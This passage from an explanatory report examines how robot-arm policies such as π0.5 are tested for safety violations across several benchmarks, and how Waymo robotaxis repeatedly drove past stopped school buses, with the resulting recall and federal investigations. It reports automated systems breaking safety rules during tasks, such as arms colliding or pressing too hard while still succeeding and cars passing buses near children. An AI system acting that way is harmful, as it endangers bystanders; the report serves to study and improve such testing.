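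The gap between π0.5 and the planner is much too large to be chance. CuRobo completed most of the trials and never collided, so the scenes generally had a safe solution. But CuRobo is given the exact position of everything in the scene, while π0.5 has to estimate positions from camera images. π0.5's collisions could come from misjudging distances or from a weak tendency to avoid obstacles. The collision rate doesn't distinguish these causes, but probes might.

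### Arms that never get close

π0.5 neither succeeded nor collided in almost four out of ten trials. Across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues found failures in which arms stopped too cautiously, swung back and forth until time ran out, got stuck in awkward positions or reached for the wrong object. An arm that stalls before it reaches the obstacle records no collision, whether or not it would have avoided the obstacle. After training on 500 demonstrations per task, π0.5 collided in 16% of the trials that ended in either success or a collision.

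*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem directly on household tasks with rules such as not toppling anything and closing a jar before lifting it. It counts a trial as engaged once the arm touches an object that matters to the task. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 broke a rule in 54% of engaged trials. Its rate across all trials was only 22%, because it engaged in only 41% of them.

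The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 8,000 demonstrations, all of which completed the task without breaking a rule. π0.5 now engaged in 84% of trials and broke a rule in 21% of those, so its overall violation rate fell to 17.5%. The overall rate of its predecessor, π0, rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because it touched things more often, even though it had become less likely to break a rule when it engaged.

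Across the four fine-tuned models, 21% to 42% of engaged trials still included a violation. Peng and colleagues found that adding more of the same demonstrations didn't eliminate these violations. Their rules cover much more than collisions with obstacles, so these rates don't contradict the lower ones in LIBERO-Safety. The results show that a policy trained on violation-free demonstrations can still break the same rules that the researchers used to select those demonstrations.

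### Taking the obstacle away

A policy might avoid collisions by memorising the planner's curved paths. To check this, Cui and colleagues removed every obstacle from scenes in the tabletop suite and ran π0.5 again. The training data contained no scenes without obstacles. The arm went straight to its target instead of repeating a curved path.

This counterfactual test suggests that the detour is a response to the obstacles, and it is evidence against the idea that π0.5 is cautious everywhere. The researchers go further and describe the result as emergent spatial reasoning, but a simpler habit could also produce it. The table compares three policies that might result from demonstrations in which a bottle usually blocks the direct route and the arm usually passes it on the left.

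| Scene | Avoids wherever the bottle is | Swings left if it sees a bottle | Always swings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle in the usual place | Swings left | Swings left | Swings left |
| Bottle removed | Goes straight | Goes straight | Swings left |
| Bottle moved to the left | Goes straight | Hits the bottle | Hits the bottle |

A tester can detect a policy that always swings left by removing the bottle, but has to move the bottle to detect one that swings left whenever it sees a bottle.

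A separate experiment in the same suite did move the objects. On level 0, the share of trials in which π0.5 collided rose from 2.7% to 6.3%, while its success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, so a tester who looked only at success would have barely noticed a change. The collision rates are consistent with 8 and 19 collisions in 300 trials each. Chance would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time, and this was the largest of six changes the researchers tried, so the increase is uncertain. Still, if π0.5 mostly relied on a fixed detour, moving the obstacles would probably have caused far more collisions. Replacing the obstacles with unfamiliar ones raised the rate only to 3.3%.

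The removal test's main weakness is that the researchers report it as an illustration, without numbers. They don't say how many scenes they tried, how often the arm went straight, or how much shorter its path became. They also didn't remove a harmless object for comparison, so other changes to the table might have straightened the path too. A stronger test would start the arm from the same position in each scene and measure its path with the obstacle in place, with it removed, with it moved, and with only a harmless object removed.

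Testers can also make the opposite edit. *SafeCasa* (2026) describes a dataset whose makers put an obstacle on the arm's original path, so repeating the motion causes a collision. They also recorded people completing the task by going around the obstacle, which shows that a safe route exists.

For rules that depend on what an object is rather than where it is, *HazardArena* (2026) uses pairs of scenes that require the same movement. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a stovetop in the second. If it can do the first and also starts doing the second, its behaviour doesn't differ between the safe and unsafe scenes, so there is no difference that a lack of skill could explain.

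### Successful but unsafe

Most robot-arm policies learn from ordinary demonstrations, and their developers usually report only whether the task got done. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 published policies on the unchanged scenes of LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks. They then checked each recording against limits on what the arm may do, which task-success scores leave out. For example, the arm may not press on anything with more than 200 newtons of force (roughly the weight of a 20 kg object), push a bystander object more than 5 mm or hit itself.

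Fifteen of the policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, but 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes and broke at least one limit in 22.4%. On a set of kitchen tasks, the most successful of nine policies succeeded in 81.9% of episodes and another succeeded in 43.1%, but both were unsafe in about half of their episodes.

These rates depend heavily on the limits. Averaged over the 18 tabletop policies, 21.9% of episodes were unsafe. Halving the force limit raised this to 39.1%, and relaxing all the main limits together lowered it to 5.1%. Many of the force violations lasted only one control step (a twentieth of a second). When the researchers required a violation to last at least two steps in a row, the range for the fifteen policies fell to 10–22%.

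Some tasks may also be difficult or impossible to complete within the limits. Every policy broke a limit in every successful episode of one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter. Fan and colleagues point out that this suggests a problem with the task as posed, although it doesn't prove the violations were unavoidable.

Some of the unsafe behaviour may come from the demonstrations. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) added a damage meter to two robot simulators and had people demonstrate household tasks with and without seeing the meter. A policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped a countertop successfully every time, but did so without damaging anything only 35% of the time.

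Two policies also controlled a real arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf and pour water near a laptop. The policy trained on demonstrations from people who couldn't see the meter behaved unsafely in 75% of 20 trials. The policy trained only on demonstrations with little or no damage did so in 15%.

Training on violations can help if they are labeled as violations. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful episodes from the policy π0.5. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe episode that started from the same position, and they trained the policy to prefer the safe one. On one suite of tasks, unsafe episodes fell from 15.0% to an average of 9.2%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Clean demonstrations can't provide this contrast because they show only safe behavior.

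### When something blocks the usual path

Standard LIBERO scenes rarely test whether a policy avoids obstacles, because the objects are seldom in the arm's way. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it blocking the arm's path. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600.

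A version of π0.5 trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations avoided collisions in only 17.1% of episodes, or 18.7% when the researchers prevented the arm from rotating its gripper. A collision doesn't end the episode in this benchmark, and the unrestricted policy completed its task in 57.8% of episodes, so at least 40.7% of its episodes included both a collision and a success.

Hu and colleagues also built a safety filter. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, other software locates it, and the filter changes the arm's movement as little as possible to keep the gripper clear. The filter raised collision avoidance from 17.1% to 68.9% without retraining π0.5, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. As with Park and colleagues' filter, the rule comes from outside the policy. Sometimes the filter steered the arm around the obstacle into positions that were rare in the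 training data, such as high above the table, and the policy then failed to finish the task.

### Why the three benchmarks can't be ranked

All three benchmarks tested a version of π0.5, and it is tempting to put the results in order.

| | LIBERO-Safety | SafeVLA-Bench | SafeLIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Collision-free detours | Ordinary demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations |
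| Test scenes | New hand-held obstacles | Standard scenes | Obstacles added near the target or in the path |
| What counts | Collisions | Breaking any applicable limit | Any collision |
| After a violation | Episode ends | Episode continues | Episode continues |
| Rate for π0.5 | 10.0% | 22.4% | 82.9% |

The 10.0% and 82.9% come from different scenes as well as different training data, so the eightfold difference doesn't measure how much safer collision-free demonstrations made the policy. An obstacle directly in the arm's path causes more collisions than one slightly to the side, whatever the policy has learned. Few of the standard scenes require the arm to avoid an obstacle, so the 22.4% doesn't show that ordinary policies are fairly good at it.

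The benchmarks also define violations differently. An arm that brushes a protected bottle and moves it 2 mm commits a violation in LIBERO-Safety but probably not in SafeVLA-Bench. Pressing a bowl onto a shelf with too much force is a violation in SafeVLA-Bench but may not be one in LIBERO-Safety or SafeLIBERO. Success rates aren't comparable either, because an arm that knocks over a bottle and then finishes its task succeeds in SafeLIBERO but fails in LIBERO-Safety.

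A fair comparison would test differently trained policies on the same scenes under the same rules. Cui and colleagues come closest with a control experiment in which they fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations without obstacles, then tested it under LIBERO-Safety's rules.

| Training before the test | Succeeded | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no fine-tuning | 0.7% | 75.7% |
| π0.5, obstacle-free demonstrations | 18.7% | 60.3% |
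| OpenVLA-OFT, no fine-tuning | 0.0% | 80.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, obstacle-free demonstrations | 10.7% | 64.0% |

The researchers don't say which tasks this control covered, so its 60.3% can't be compared exactly with the 10.0% on hand-held obstacles. But every collision rate they report for π0.5 after training on the detours is below 13%, so differences between tasks are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

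Neither dataset showed the arm hitting an obstacle. The obstacle-free demonstrations had nothing to hit, so only the other dataset showed what to do when something was in the way.

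## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Researchers can check for violations at every step in a simulator, but most violations on public roads go unrecorded unless a camera is in the right place. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all its buses, and starting in August 2025 they repeatedly recorded Waymo's robotaxis driving past buses that had stopped for children.

An American school bus that stops to let children on or off flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On an undivided two-lane road, every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for it, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). They must also stay stopped, so a driver who stops but moves again too soon still breaks the rule. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from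 the National Transportation Safety Board, cites the Texas law against failing to "stop or remain stopped".

Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's school buses, complained in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, where drivers may go after stopping briefly.

### From one bus in Atlanta to 19 violations in Austin

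The federal inquiry began with a video from Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

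The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concludes that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Austin's cameras had already recorded several violations. The running total comes from Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), and from statements by district officials to CBS News, The Texas Tribune (2026) and other outlets.

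| Date | Total in Austin since August 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 12 violations | NewsNation |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 violations | Austin ISD |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 citations | CBS News |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 violations | School Transportation News |
| 29 January 2026 | 23 violations | Blad |
| 9 March 2026 | 25 tickets | The Texas Tribune |

The two January figures differ, and a ticket may arrive after the violation. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations between May 2025 and late January 2026, according to Blad. News reports from November 2026 still use older counts of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta.

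On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin district that it had updated its software. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened since then, so the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But some or all of the five cars may not have had the update yet. Waymo installed it gradually, finishing on 17 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November.

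The violation on 1 December is harder to dismiss, because by then every affected car had the new software. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute when a Waymo car passed it. Students were boarding at the time.

### Why the cars set off again

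Waymo announced a software recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The company had already installed the remedy, which didn't require bringing cars into a garage. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and wouldn't suspend service in school districts, despite a request from Texas authorities.

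Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its arm. The rule to wait for the bus conflicted with another rule in Waymo's software, which was designed to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it on.

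The rule about making way already existed, but the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and as a result it sometimes wrongly classified the car as being in the way. A car could therefore have passed a thorough school-bus test in July and failed it in September, although Waymo had changed neither the rule about buses nor the rule about making way. Testers need to repeat the school-bus test after every release, including those that seem unrelated to school buses.

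The remedy gave staying stopped for a signalling school bus priority over making way. It also improved the cars' behavior around school buses in other ways, which Waymo doesn't describe.

Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's list. Waymo may not have finished classifying them, or they may have had other causes. In some of the videos that the Austin television station KXAN reviewed for the NewsNation report, cars didn't stop for the bus at all. In others, cars drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms, stopped abruptly beside the bus, and then passed the second. Neither behavior closely matches the description of a car that waits properly and then leaves too early.

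A fix can therefore eliminate the fault it was meant for while the cars still break the rule. If engineers check only for that fault, they won't notice the other ways a car can pass a bus.

### What is public about the training

Waymo doesn't say in the recall report whether the prediction software learned from recordings of human drivers or whether engineers hand-coded the rule about making way. The company's published research on imitation describes experimental policies, not the software in these cars. Waymo has described in general terms how it searches its driving logs for problems to use in training. When KXAN asked about a separate problem, cars that ignored police officers' directions, Waymo said only that it used advanced machine learning models to prepare its cars for such situations.

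The public evidence therefore doesn't show that imitation caused the fault. A hand-written rule could have failed in the same way if it received bad predictions.

If Waymo does train on ordinary traffic, its unfiltered data would include drivers who break this rule by passing stopped school buses, as well as drivers who wait. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 passes a year, according to School Transportation News.

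### A test that ends too soon

The simplest test of this rule is to send a car towards a stopped school bus and check that the car stops. A car with the fault described in the recall report could pass that test every time. The table shows how four kinds of behaviour would do on three checks if the bus keeps its stop arm out for a minute.

| What the car does | Stops for the bus | Still stopped after 10 seconds | Still stopped when the arm folds in |
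|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until the signals end | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Treats the bus as a stop sign | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Sets off after 40 seconds | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Never moves again | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the third check detects the car that sets off after 40 seconds. The car that never moves again passes all three checks, so the tester also has to check that it leaves once the signals end.

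Averaging over time would hide the fault too. A car that waits for 55 seconds of a one-minute stop has complied for 92% of the time but has still driven past children getting on or off a bus.

Longer stops also give the software more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of wrongly driving on during each second of waiting. The chance of a violation is then 0.4% over four seconds, the length of a plan in the NAVSIM benchmark, and 1% over ten seconds, the length of Waymo's scenes in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. Over a full minute, it is 5.8%. A tester who runs 100 ten-second tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, compared with 0.2% for 100 one-minute tests. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every second, but it probably depends on what the vehicles around the car are doing, and it may rise the longer the car waits.

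NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, defines the behaviour to include passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, and passing one at any time while its arm is out.

A good counterfactual test would run the same bus stop twice, with the bus folding in its arm after 20 seconds in one run and after a minute in the other. A car that has learned the whole rule leaves after 20 seconds in the first run and keeps waiting in the second. The tester should also give the car a reason to move, for example by having it wait where it seems to block the bus's way out. On a wide, empty road, the rule about making way might never apply, and a car with the fault would probably wait as it should.

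### Four hours with seven buses

In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo some buses and a parking lot. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that he provided seven buses from different manufacturers, Waymo brought two cars, and the session lasted four hours. Waymo described the session to The Independent as a joint effort to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions".

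Hafezizadeh said there were "another two or three" violations after the session. In one, on 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus.

Data on light patterns should help a car recognise that a bus is signalling. It is less clear that the data would help with the fault in the recall report, where the car stopped or slowed for the bus and then drove on because of a wrong prediction. In a lot that is empty except for a parked bus, the car is also unlikely to predict that it is delaying anyone. The session may still have been useful if some of the other violations began with the car misreading the lights.

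Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo's cars run the same software, so each ticket was evidence about the whole fleet, but no car could improve until Waymo changed the software.

### The remote assistant's answer

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary report, released on 3 March, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January in which the car initially behaved correctly.

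At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus was stopped on a road with two through lanes in each direction. Its lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software in uncertain situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus while the Waymo car waited. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended arms. A driver behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

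This incident shows that testing the software alone isn't enough when a person can release the car. The car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer, so the incident isn't evidence that the November fix had failed. On 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo for its criteria for letting a car or a remote assistant decide to proceed past a stopped school bus.

Like the imitator described by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, the car handed the decision to a person when it was unsure. Asking gives no protection when the person's answer is wrong. A tester could check for this weakness in simulation by answering "No" while the bus is still signalling. If the car's cameras still show an extended stop arm after that answer, the software could ask again before moving.

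The NTSB is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. Its preliminary report gives no details of what the car did, and the board had not determined a probable cause for either incident.

### Whether the fix worked

NHTSA closed its evaluation in November 2026 and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents. Opening the query doesn't mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

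Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the number of incidents is confidential. It also quotes Waymo's response that the company has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March".

Both statements can be true. The recalled software was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the end of the update and the start of the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year. Then 60% happened after the fix, even though the rate fell from 10 a month to 2.5. NHTSA's statement shows that cars kept passing buses after the fix, but without the counts, outsiders can't tell whether they did so more or less often.

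The Austin district reported a rate of 1.5 violations a week before the fix. By mid-January its total had risen from 19 to 24, over about five school weeks, excluding holidays. At the old rate, the cameras would have recorded seven or eight violations on average, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. So two months after the update, the district's records couldn't show whether it had helped.

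The total then rose by only about one between mid-January and 9 March, when at the old rate it would have risen by about 11. This looks like a real improvement, although tickets can arrive late and Waymo may have changed how many cars it ran near schools. The improvement came too long after the November update for that update to be the obvious cause. A later software change or better instructions for remote assistants may have helped.

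The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody records and reports the violation. Austin has cameras on every bus. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations involving driverless cars, but this is good evidence only if its buses would have recorded any that occurred. Waymo's monitoring found the earliest case of the recalled fault, in September 2025, which never led to a citation.

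Waymo has also said that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. NewsNation reports that the Austin district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations from August 2025, while its cameras had caught Waymo cars 19 times. That makes Waymo's share about 0.3%. To compare this with human driving, we would need to know what share of the cars that met stopped buses were Waymo's. Waymo did much better than average if that share was 1%, but much worse if it was 0.1%.

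In December 2025, NHTSA requested a count of how often each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. In January, Waymo said only that its cars navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Shepardson, 2026). That figure may include buses that were moving, or stopped without their signals on.

Even so, Waymo's fleet could test fairly quickly whether its cars follow the rule. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would put the true failure rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, and the cars might meet that many signalling buses within weeks. Someone would have to watch each recording until the bus folded in its stop arm, and count separately the encounters in which the car had a reason to leave early. The count would have to restart with each software release.
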